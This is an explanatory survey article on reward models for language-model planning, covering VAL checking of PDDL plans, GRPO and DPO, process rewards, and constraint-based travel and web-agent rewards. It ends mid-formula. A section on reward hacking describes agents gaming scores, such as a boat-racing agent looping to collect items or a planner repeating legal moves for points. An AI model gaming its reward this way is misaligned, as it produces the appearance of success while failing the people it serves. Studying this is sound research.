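# Reward models as feedback for language-model planning: rule-based, learned and data-derived designs and how they fail

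## What does a reward model do for a language model that plans?

A language model asked for a plan writes a sequence of actions, or a proposal for action, meant to reach a stated goal. A reward model is a function that takes such a plan and returns a numerical score. Developers use the score either to adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring plans become more likely, or to choose among plans without changing the weights. According to *Large Language Models for Planning*, a survey by Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), the function may be based on rules, a trained model or data. Many papers reserve the term "reward model" for trained neural networks, but the broader sense, which also includes short checking programs, suits planning better because programs can check a good share of plans.

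### Planning problems, PDDL and VAL

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that long predates language models, define a planning problem as a tuple (S, A, T, s_init, S_goal), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, T is a transition function that gives the state each action leads to, s_init is the initial state and S_goal is a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s_init to some state in S_goal, with each new state given by sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ).

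The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. Suppose there are four blocks, with A on B, D on C, and B and C on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. A state is one arrangement of the blocks together with whatever the hand holds, and four blocks allow 125 states. The transition function covers only legal moves, so the hand cannot pick up B while A is on it. The shortest solutions take six actions, because three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. One is to unstack A from B, put A down, unstack D from C, put D down, pick up B, and stack B on C.

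*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a plan as executable if every action is legal in the state where it is taken, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. A plan that opens with "pick up B" is not executable. A plan that stops once D is on the table is executable but not valid. A plan that lifts A and sets it down three times before continuing to the goal is valid but wasteful, and a score based only on validity will not reflect the waste.

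The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for such problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL description has two files. The domain file lists the types of objects, the relations that can hold among them and the available actions, each with the conditions that allow it and the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, for example, a block can be picked up only if it is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The program VAL takes both files and a plan, and checks whether every step is legal and the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails, VAL reports the first failing step and the conditions that step did not meet. It needs no reference answer, so any valid plan passes, however odd. But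 somebody has to write the PDDL, and VAL cannot detect a rule that the writer left out. Nobody has a transition function (the rules for what each action changes) for a research proposal, and only a partial one exists for a week-long trip to Lisbon.

### Where the score enters

**Reinforcement learning** changes the language model's weights. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. These states and actions differ from those of the puzzle, where "Unstack A from B" is one action but takes several tokens to write. The reward is usually zero until the last token, when the finished answer gets its score.

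A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer i gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average instead. *DeepDiver* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. When each answer gets only one score, all its tokens carry the same advantage, so training makes a sound opening in a failed plan less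 likely along with the rest of the plan.

If all the plans in a group get the same score, every numerator in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the plans all passed or all failed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely vary. Leaving out the division removes that bias but also gives less weight to prompts where nearly every answer fails and a few succeed, as often happens with hard planning problems.

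**Preference training** works from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, which trains on such pairs with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through, starts from the policy that would be optimal for a reward r if straying from a reference model π_ref carried a penalty of strength β:

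π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The prompt is x, the answer is y, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one compares them. Writing y_w for the better answer, y_l for the worse and σ for the logistic function, the probability that y_w wins is

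σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

and training pushes this probability up over the whole set of pairs. The loss contains no separate reward network. A planning score can still enter one stage earlier, by settling which plan in each pair is the better one. Cao and colleagues describe work in which Jiao and colleagues scored the steps of trajectories (a trajectory being the full record of a run), ranked the trajectories by those scores and then applied DPO. Only the order gets through to the training. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

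**Best-of-n selection** leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The language model writes n plans, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. If each plan independently has probability p of being valid, at least one of n is valid with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a perfect checker, a model that gets one plan in five right would therefore reach 89% with ten tries. A fallible scorer achieves less because it sometimes ranks a bad plan above a valid one. Developers can also use the selected plans as training examples, which is called rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek did this for its R1 model, combining selected answers with other material in a set of about 800,000 examples.

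**Tree search** applies the score to unfinished plans. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' version of the well-known Tree of Thoughts method, the model writes three extensions of each partial plan, each one to three actions long. A separate call rates every extension from 0 to 10, and the two best go on to the next round. After six rounds, the model completes the best remaining plan. A mistakenly low early score cannot be corrected, since the search never returns to a branch it has dropped. In their experiment, the method used about 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, and it did worse with three of the four models. The models were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, without training for long reasoning, and each rated its own partial plans, so poor scoring may have contributed to the weak results as much as the search did.

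### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is one score for the finished plan or its result. A process reward scores each intermediate step, and a network trained to give such scores is called a process reward model (PRM). Suppose a plan for the four blocks gets five actions right and then stacks B on D. A pass-or-fail outcome reward gives this plan zero, the same score as a plan that opens with an illegal move. A process reward can credit the five good steps and mark the sixth as wrong.

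Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but Cao and colleagues describe them as complex to design and say they need a lot of computation and data. The best-known early example comes from mathematics rather than planning. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label every reasoning step, and later projects replaced the annotators with automatic estimates.

A step score should measure whether a step keeps the goal within reach, as well as whether it is legal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing a box into a corner is legal but can ruin a plan, because the box can never come out again. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions of eight types, then fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best-fitting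 statistical model had two separate abilities, and strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The ability to tell whether an action is allowed and what it changes grew with model size and longer reasoning, while the ability to tell whether a goal can still be reached hardly changed. The language models were answering questions, not scoring plans for training, but if the pattern carries over, a network's step scores should be trusted more on legality than on progress.

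### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A reward stands in for what people want but seldom matches it exactly. Reward hacking is earning a high score without serving the purpose behind it. Yang and colleagues give the classic case of a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, if a planner in Blocksworld earns a point for every legal move, its best policy is to keep lifting one block and putting it down again for as long as the rules permit.

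Over-optimisation is the point in training or search after which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The term refers to this divergence as optimisation pressure grows, whereas hacking refers to the policy's behaviour. Khalaf and colleagues, as reported by Yang and colleagues, found that with methods that select or steer answers without retraining, true performance improves at first, peaks and then declines, and that some decline is often unavoidable however carefully the procedure is run. They propose estimating where the peak lies and stopping there.

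Yang and colleagues argue that every reward component added to guide learning gives a policy one more thing to exploit, and that a single score at the end is harder to hack because it leaves fewer openings. Their argument conflicts with the case for process rewards. It isn't clear that doing without an explicit reward network helps either. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation shows up under DPO, and asked whether a slight performance drop in one of its experiments was an example.

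### Feedback from the environment

An agent that acts also gets feedback from its environment, such as a web page loading or returning an error, a booking going through, or a block falling. Cao and colleagues treat this environmental feedback as separate from reward-model feedback, and the distinction holds well enough in simple cases. The environment shows the consequences of an action only after it is taken, and the agent or its developers must still interpret them. A reward model can judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

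The line between environmental feedback and a reward model blurs when a program turns the environment's result into a number. Cao and colleagues count an interpreter's check on generated code as environmental feedback, while Yang and colleagues list passing unit tests among rule-based rewards, though in both cases a machine runs the code and checks the result. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built their agents' environment from the validator itself, so the same program simulates the world and judges the actions. Each time an agent proposes an action, the software appends it to the actions so far and validates the whole sequence again. The description of the world that the agent can request also comes from the validator's trace. On the broad definition of a reward model, the function that maps an end state to a score counts as one, but the raw error message or changed web page does not.

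### How well language models plan now

For several years, studies usually found that language models could not plan reliably. In February 2025, Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues still considered them unsuited to planning on their own in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still describes standard models as consistently failing on Blocksworld problems with more than a few blocks, citing work from 2023 and 2024.

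A comparison by Corrêa and colleagues overturned that picture. It first appeared in November 2025 and has since added newer models. The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks. The models received the PDDL files and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners, which are search programs written for planning, had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced all names with random strings, which does not affect classical planners.

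| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results varied considerably by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in the Spanner domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The classical planners ran on a single processor core, typically for seconds, and they still have a decisive advantage when the task requires a shortest plan.

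Later tests support the same conclusion, with some reservations. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, while neither of two classical planners solved more than 65% in either. However, the researchers had chosen problems that would strain the planners and gave them 300 seconds. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for Blocksworld tasks with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA began to struggle at about 25. But over that whole series, the model solved about 58% of tasks and only 21% optimally, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of near-perfect precision.

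The newest models can solve planning problems reliably but use many more moves than necessary. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for complete solutions to 4-by-4 sliding puzzles in one response, without tools. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the goal in all 960 attempts, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, managed 56%. But on puzzles whose shortest solution took 40 moves, the ratio of shortest to actual length averaged only 0.54 to 0.63 for the three strong models. A pass-or-fail reward under GRPO would give these three models no training signal on these puzzles, since every plan in a group would score the same, but a reward for short plans would provide one.

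Unfamiliar wording is still a weakness. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Zhu (2026) built a model that searches for confusing names for actions and objects, rather than training a planner. The worst names cut planning performance by more than 70%. Plans for using software tools are harder to assess because most have no equivalent of VAL. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to compare plans with reference trajectories. They tested twelve models, none as recent as Astra or Fable 5. GPT-5 did best on complete plans, with 74.5% correct, though that figure includes any errors the judge model made. On a matched subset, adding irrelevant tools to the list lowered GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4%. It also declined only 40% of the tasks that lacked necessary information.

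## How do rule-based, learned and data-derived rewards differ?

Cao and colleagues write that a reward model can be "rule-based, model-learned, or learned from data", but they do not define the three terms. The last two overlap, since any trained network has learned from data. The survey's examples don't clarify the terms, because they are sorted into outcome rewards and process rewards instead. For instance, Cao and colleagues list WebRL, in which a language model judges whether a web agent has completed its task, under outcome rewards along with SCoRe, which builds on a right-or-wrong score for each answer.

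The terms are easier to tell apart if they refer to where the standard for a good plan comes from. In a rule-based reward, people write down conditions and a program computes the score from them. A learned reward relies on a neural network's judgement, whether developers trained the network to score plans or only prompted it to. In a data-derived reward, software extracts the labels or criteria from existing records, such as earlier runs, the output of a classical planner or published papers. A network trained on hand-made labels therefore counts as learned, but the same network counts as data-derived if software took the labels from planner output.

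The distinction matters most when a score is wrong. Developers can correct a faulty rule by editing it. To correct a faulty learned judgement, they need more training examples or a different prompt, and neither is certain to work. A faulty data-derived score may come from errors in the records or in how the software read them, and more training on the same labels will only reproduce the fault.

### A museum on its closing day

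Suppose a traveller asks for a three-day trip under $900 with no flights. The language model proposes an $860 plan that uses trains but includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed.

A rule-based reward catches the mistake only if one of its rules covers it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, wrote thirteen conditions for a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests. The conditions cover the budget and a ban on flights, and forbid visiting the same attraction twice, but none concerns opening hours. *Planner-R1* (2025) turned this benchmark into a training task in which a plan earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format and meets all the constraints, and 0 otherwise. The museum plan would earn the full reward if nothing else were wrong with it.

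*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing rule on opening hours. Its program gives 0 to a well-formatted plan that breaks this or another commonsense rule, while a plan that passes these checks starts from 2 and earns further points for quality. To check opening hours, a program also needs a list of them, such as the *ChinaTravel* (2024) database, which gives the hours for each of its 3,413 attractions.

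A program may detect the mistake but barely penalise it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed some tasks in *DeepPlanning* so that an important attraction is closed on the planned day. Their program checks eight aspects of common sense, each worth an eighth of a point, and gives a separate point if the plan meets all the user's stated requests. A plan whose only fault is visiting a closed attraction gets 7/8 for common sense and 1 for the requests, an average of 0.94. It gets 0 on the benchmark's strict measure, which requires a perfect score on both. Such mistakes are common. In 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, Zhang and colleagues counted 86 violations of limits that the user had not stated, a category that includes both closing days and flights with too few seats.

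A learned reward might catch the mistake without anyone having written a rule for it. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts the language model DeepSeek-R1 to check itineraries against human-written criteria. The model first judges whether the whole itinerary is feasible, then compares it with the reply from each tool the agent used. This comparison could reveal that the museum is closed if a reply included the closing day. But the agent's tool for looking up places returns an address, so the closing day would probably have to come from a web search. Without that information, DeepSeek-R1 would catch the mistake only if it had learned the museum's hours in training and applied them here.

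A data-derived reward depends on what the records contain. If they are travellers' reports that include complaints about locked doors, software may extract a criterion about opening hours. If they are itineraries that people saved before travelling, some will include visits to places that are closed at the planned time, and a plan that resembles them may score well. A classical planner would label such a visit illegal, but only if the formal description of the task included opening hours.

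Only the rule-based design catches a visit to a closed museum every time, provided that somebody wrote the rule and the database has the correct opening hours. But a rule about opening hours catches nothing else. A learned reward model might mark down a plan that takes a family with toddlers to three military museums in one afternoon, but the rule would not, as long as all three were open.

### Origin, granularity and output

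A reward can score the whole plan or each step, regardless of where its standard comes from. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that both outcome and process rewards can come from rules or trained models. Its example of a rule-based process reward is R1-VL, which compares keywords from the reasoning steps with predefined rules.

Planning systems use most of these combinations. *Behavior2Trip* (2026), a method for personalised travel planning, subtracts a point if any tool call returns an error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) trains a network on step labels derived from PDDL problems. Cao and colleagues also describe Wei and colleagues' work on software engineering, where the reward measures how closely the text of a proposed code change matches a recorded one.

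| Origin of the standard | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | *Planner-R1*: 1 if the itinerary meets every constraint, otherwise 0 | *Behavior2Trip*: penalty for a failed tool call (a partial fit) |
| Network's judgement | WebRL: a language model judges whether the web task is complete | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts: 0 to 10 for each partial plan |
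| Existing records | Wei and colleagues: similarity to a recorded code change | *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*: a network trained on PDDL-derived step labels |

*Behavior2Trip* only partly qualifies as a process reward because it applies the penalty to the whole run, so the score doesn't show which call failed. VAL could provide a process reward, since it reports the first failing step. DeepTravel has a similar problem to *Behavior2Trip*. Its verifier checks the itinerary against every turn of the run, but the reward is 1 if all the checks succeed and 0 otherwise. It would count as a process reward only if the policy received a separate score for each check.

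The form of a scorer's output can also vary independently. It may be a number, a choice between two plans or a written critique. The language-model judge in *TripTailor* (2025) compares two travel plans on points such as the variety of experiences and the pace of the trip. DPO needs only a choice of this kind, but GRPO needs a number for each answer. A choice alone hides faults that the plans share, because one plan still wins even if both include the closed museum. A critique could mention the museum, but it has to be converted into a number or a choice before either training method can use it.

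Accuracy can also depend on whether a model compares plans or scores them separately. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with travel experts on 58% of pairs when it compared the two plans directly, and on 52% when it scored each plan separately. Ties explain the gap, since separate scoring reached 61% when pairs with equal scores were excluded.

### Rewards of mixed origin

Every reward needs a standard for judging plans and something that applies it to each plan. In a purely rule-based reward, people supply the standard and a program applies it. Many other designs combine the two differently, and their names can be misleading.

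*AutoRule* (2025) calls its reward rule-based, although language models do most of the work. Software extracts the rules from a language model's reasoning, and another model call decides whether an answer satisfies each one. With K rules and a verdict sᵢ of 0 or 1 on each, the score is

r = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

Training adds this to the score of an ordinary learned reward model and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. *AutoRule* argues that yes-or-no questions reduce the risk of reward hacking because they are easier to judge correctly than fine differences in quality. That is plausible, but a network still makes every judgement and can get any of them wrong. The design therefore combines data-derived criteria with learned judgement.

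In *RLAR* (2026), a coding agent writes the reward functions. Those labelled rule-based include functions that check whether an answer exactly matches a reference or whether code passes its unit tests. Others detect contradictions, which is hard to reduce to a simple program. People can read and test these functions like any other code, but no person chose the conditions they check.

DeepTravel uses a network to apply human-written criteria. It belongs with the learned rewards because the network determines what satisfies a criterion such as geographic plausibility. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* trains a network on PDDL-derived labels, which can be exact, but the network has to generalise from them and may score an unfamiliar plan wrongly. The source of the labels still affects performance. With the same architecture and training procedure, a network trained only on these labels did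 best on PDDL reasoning but worse on most other benchmarks than networks trained on natural-language reasoning.

Qu and colleagues combine rule-based, learned and data-derived rewards in one score. Programs check feasibility and most aspects of quality, while a language model judges others, such as whether the plan includes famous sights. The researchers fitted thirteen weights for these aspects to 1,468 comparisons by travel experts. The weights are a borderline case of data-derived criteria, because the researchers commissioned the comparisons for this purpose. For reinforcement learning, they used only the rule-based part of the score so that the policy could not learn to exploit the language-model judge.

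The rule-based part ranks the tested planning methods in much the same order as the full score on some requests but not on others. The rank correlation was 0.85 when users gave only a destination and a duration, to which the researchers added preferences from a fixed list, but −0.07 on free-form requests. The lower figure is partly due to the weights, because on free-form requests the language model's judgment of whether the plan does what the user asked can add more points than all the other quality measures together.

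### How published surveys group rewards

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) divide rewards into model-based, rule-based and self-reward. In self-reward, a model improves from its own feedback, without additional rules or external models. A model that scores its own plans can reinforce its own errors, a danger that this category shows but a division by origin hides. The Tree of Thoughts agents had this weakness because they rated their own partial plans, but a division by origin would class their scores simply as learned. The boundary of self-reward is unclear, however, because Pan and colleagues exclude the reward implicit in DPO on the grounds that it derives from a reference model, yet include a method by Fei and colleagues that uses this reward.

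Pan and colleagues' model-based group doesn't distinguish rewards by where their labels came from. It includes both networks trained on human step labels and Math-Shepherd, a scorer for mathematics whose labels come from sampling many continuations of each step and recording how often they reach the right answer. Pan and colleagues separate scores for whether the steps so far are correct from scores for how likely those steps are to lead to success. But they apply this distinction, like the one between outcome and process rewards, only within the model-based group. They describe rule-based rewards as typically sparse and binary, so a program that checks each action fits poorly into their scheme. They also rate the risk of reward hacking as low for rules, with mathematics and code as the typical uses. That rating doesn't apply to travel plans, where a list of rules can omit something as basic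 as opening hours.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on models with trainable parameters, so its classification largely excludes checking programs such as VAL. It distinguishes human from AI preferences, which is close to a division by origin, but labels from a classical planner are neither. It also groups models by mechanism. A discriminative model has an extra output layer that gives a score, a generative model writes its judgement as text, and an implicit model, as in DPO, has no separate scorer. This grouping helps someone building a scorer, but two models with the same mechanism may have learned from entirely different standards.

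Yang and colleagues separate trained scorers from prompted judges, though the term "learned reward" covers both. A trained scorer depends on its labelled examples, while a prompted judge depends on its instructions and what the underlying model already knows. However, they count rules extracted by a language model as rule-based even when another language model checks them.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating the axes separately. It classifies rewards as rule-based or data-driven, numerical or non-numerical, explicit or implicit, and general or fine-grained. But its "data-driven" group includes both human preferences and labels that software extracts from records. For planning, these sources are very different. A classical planner's labels follow from the formal description of the task, whereas when three experts judged each pair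 of travel plans for Qu and colleagues, all three agreed only 59% of the time.

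## How does a program score a plan, and what do its rules miss?

To score a plan, a program needs a task description precise enough to check the plan against, and a number for each possible result of the check. For PDDL problems, the description already exists and VAL checks the plan, so developers only have to choose the numbers. For travel plans and web tasks, they also have to write most of the conditions that a plan must meet.

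### Training on VAL's verdict

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 4,000 problems per domain, solved each one with a classical planner called Probe, and confirmed the plans with VAL. Through supervised training, the model learned to reproduce Probe's plans token by token. After three passes through the data, it wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains.

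The researchers then tried VAL as the teacher instead. They started from a model with one epoch of supervised training, because the original model earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. This model wrote plans in a compact format without timestamps or parentheses. Each training step has five stages:

1. The model reads the domain and the problem and writes three plans, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
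2. A decoder restores the timestamps and parentheses that VAL expects, leaving the actions as they are.
3. VAL runs each plan and reports whether it reaches the goal and, if not, what went wrong.
4. The software turns the report into a reward. A valid plan earns 1.0, and a plan that runs but does not reach the goal earns 0.1. A plan containing an action whose preconditions do not hold gets −0.1. A plan with a syntax error, or one that fails in some other way, gets 0.0.
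5. GRPO compares the three rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

The starting model wrote valid plans for 51.9% of problems. This rose to 80.1% after half an epoch of this training and was 78.1% after a full epoch. Three epochs of supervised training in the same compact format reached only 72.2%, so feedback from VAL worked better than supervised training in that format. Supervised training in the standard format did best, at 82.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

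Results varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In Blocksworld, supervised training in the compact format ended at 4%, while the model trained with VAL reached 92%. In Parking, a domain about rearranging double-parked cars, supervised training reached 62% and the VAL-trained model only 14%. Belcamino and colleagues describe this as damage from the VAL reward, but the model may never have learned Parking. In the standard format, the supervised model solved only 10% of Parking problems after one epoch and 50% after two, and the VAL-trained model had been through only one supervised epoch before the reward was introduced. Its Parking score at that point would show whether it had learned the domain, but the researchers report only its average. A shortage of early successes can't fully explain the result, because Satellite was just as hard after one supervised epoch, at 6%,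 yet the VAL-trained model reached 34% there, about twice the score after three supervised epochs.

Every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains outside the training data. The plans had correct syntax and rarely broke a precondition, but they looped without getting closer to the goal. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in larger models, which were better at judging legality than at judging whether a goal was still reachable. The purely supervised versions failed in the same way, so the VAL reward didn't cause the failure, but it didn't fix it either. The experiment used one small model, ten training domains and two test domains, which is too limited to establish whether a VAL reward would generalise better in a larger model.

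Training with VAL was also slow. A supervised epoch took about 18 hours on one graphics processor, while an epoch with VAL took roughly five times as long on two, because the model had to generate three plans for every problem and VAL had to check them all. In return, the method needs no reference plans after the first epoch, and checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one, but in this experiment the saving did not make up for the extra training time. Developers can also run the checks in advance, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* to label preference pairs.

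### What GRPO does to the reward scale

The scale puts success far above everything else. But GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of three, a reward's effect on training can differ from what its size on the scale suggests.

| Plans in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One valid, one that misses the goal, one that breaks a precondition | 1.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.39, −0.49, −0.91 |
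| One that VAL cannot parse, two that break a precondition | 0.0, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| One that misses the goal, two that break a precondition | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| Three with the same result | equal | no signal |

The first group works as intended. In the second group every plan fails, but the unparseable one has the highest reward because 0.0 is more than −0.1. GRPO therefore makes the unparseable plan more likely and the two parseable plans less likely. The update is as strong as it would be for a successful plan, since rewards of 1.0, −0.1 and −0.1 give the same advantages. Whenever one plan in a group of three scores higher than two equal ones, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The third group has a milder form of the same problem, because a plan can get its 0.1 by lifting a block and putting it down again.

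This is calculated from the published scale, and Belcamino and colleagues do not report that their model drifted towards unparseable plans. Such groups were probably rare, since the supervised epoch had already taught the model to write well-formed plans. Their settings also list a top-k of 1, which would normally make the model always pick the most likely token. All three plans would then be identical, and GRPO would have nothing to compare. The model clearly did learn, so the entry is probably a mistake.

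Giving unparseable plans the lowest reward removes the problem in the second group. *SLoSa* (2026), a method for training small models to plan robot tasks safely, does this. It gives a format error −1 and a successful plan 1, and assigns the other three possible outcomes ranges of rewards ordered by severity. Within a range, the reward depends on how far the plan still is from the goal, which a classical planner calculates by using a state from the plan as the initial state of a new problem. Belcamino and colleagues' scale instead gives a plan that breaks down −0.1 whether it does so at the second action or the fortieth.

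### Checking more than validity

VAL accepts a valid plan even if it is wasteful. *ProtoReasoning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second check for tasks that ask for the lowest-cost plan. The classical planning system Fast Downward finds the lowest possible cost, and a model's plan counts as correct only if VAL accepts it and its cost matches that minimum.

The cost check needs a planner to find the optimum, which takes a lot of computation for large problems. It also fails a plan that is one action too long just as it fails one that is thirty too long. The ratio of shortest to actual length, which Cheng and Ling used to measure solutions to sliding puzzles, would give a more gradual reward.

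He and colleagues use two other tasks in which a valid plan can still be a wrong answer. In one, the model receives part of a plan and must fill in the missing actions. It could ignore the given part and write a valid plan of its own, so the program also checks that every given action is in its exact position. In the other, the model must put a jumbled list of actions in order, and the program checks that it has neither dropped nor added any. He and colleagues used all these checks to filter supervised training data, not to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Adding 2,424 planning examples and 4,196 logic examples to a model's training data raised its score on an internal planning test from 46.7% to 53.0%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the planning examples.

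### Travel constraints and partial credit

The pass-or-fail reward in *Planner-R1*, based on Xie and colleagues' travel benchmark, is the strictest version of a more general formula:

r = r_schema × (λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

The first factor, r_schema, is 1 if the itinerary has the required format and 0 otherwise. The variable c is the share of commonsense constraints that the itinerary meets, and h is the share of the user's stated constraints that it meets. The prompt does not mention the commonsense constraints, such as the rule that two journeys must not overlap. C is 1 only if the itinerary meets every commonsense constraint, H is 1 only if it meets every stated constraint, and P is 1 only if it meets every constraint of both kinds. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ determine how much partial credit the reward gives.

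With all five weights set to 1, an itinerary that meets seven of eight commonsense constraints and everything the user asked for scores 7/8 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 out of 5. If the weights for c and h, the fractions of commonsense and user constraints met, are 0, it scores 1 out of 3. If only P counts, it scores 0, because P requires every constraint to be met. *Planner-R1* calls the five-weight version "process-level", but the program computes it from the finished itinerary, so it is an outcome reward with partial credit.

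The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 180 travel requests, with eight attempts per request and five training runs for each reward. The table shows the average share of test itineraries that met every constraint after 500 training steps.

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each constraint | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Credit for complete categories | 13.3% | 44.1% |
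| Full pass only | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| All three in sequence | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The smaller model needed partial credit to learn. Before training, it produced no usable itineraries on the test set, so a pass-or-fail reward gave it almost nothing to learn from, and all five runs with that reward collapsed. The larger model learned about equally well from every version of the reward, with differences within the margin of error. Before training, it met every constraint on only 0.6% of test requests. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 5% of the time, which was apparently enough to start from. When the researchers trained both models for longer with partial credit, their average scores peaked at 56.4% and 56.9%. GPT-5 scored 21.2% without training on the task.

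*Planner-R1* cites work by Hao and colleagues that did much better on this benchmark, reaching 93.9% by translating the requests into formal constraints for an external solver. If all the rules can be written into a program, another program can often satisfy them directly. Training a model on the rules makes more sense if it also has to handle requests that are hard to translate into formal constraints.

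DeepTravel's language-model verifier also checks constraints. To save computation, Ning and colleagues compare an itinerary with the tool replies only if it passes the feasibility check, but the comparison affects the results more than the feasibility check does. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the comparison, its pass rate on hard requests without personal constraints fell from 20.2% to 5.3%. This somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the same verifier graded the test, including the comparison left out of training. In the human evaluation, leaving out the comparison lowered the pass rate from 70% to 58%, while leaving out the feasibility check lowered it to 66%.

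The verifier agreed with human annotators on 82% of 200 sampled itineraries. After the labels were rechecked, the verifier's accuracy was 89% and the annotators' was 93%. Ordinary code could probably prevent some of the verifier's remaining errors by comparing an itinerary's train times and hotel prices with the tool replies.

### A composite reward for web agents

Websites don't come with a formal description of what each click does. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a partial map by merging an agent's repeated attempts at the same task into a tree, in which each node is a state of a web page. It treats two states as the same if their addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed.

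Merging the attempts removes contradictions from the training data. A simple labelling scheme marks every action in a successful attempt as right and every action in a failed attempt as wrong, even when both contain the same click on the same page. Such conflicts affected 38.7% of the raw data for one set of tasks and 27.0% for another.

Each action in the tree then gets a reward with four parts:

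R = R_acc + R_format + R_red + α · R_subgoal

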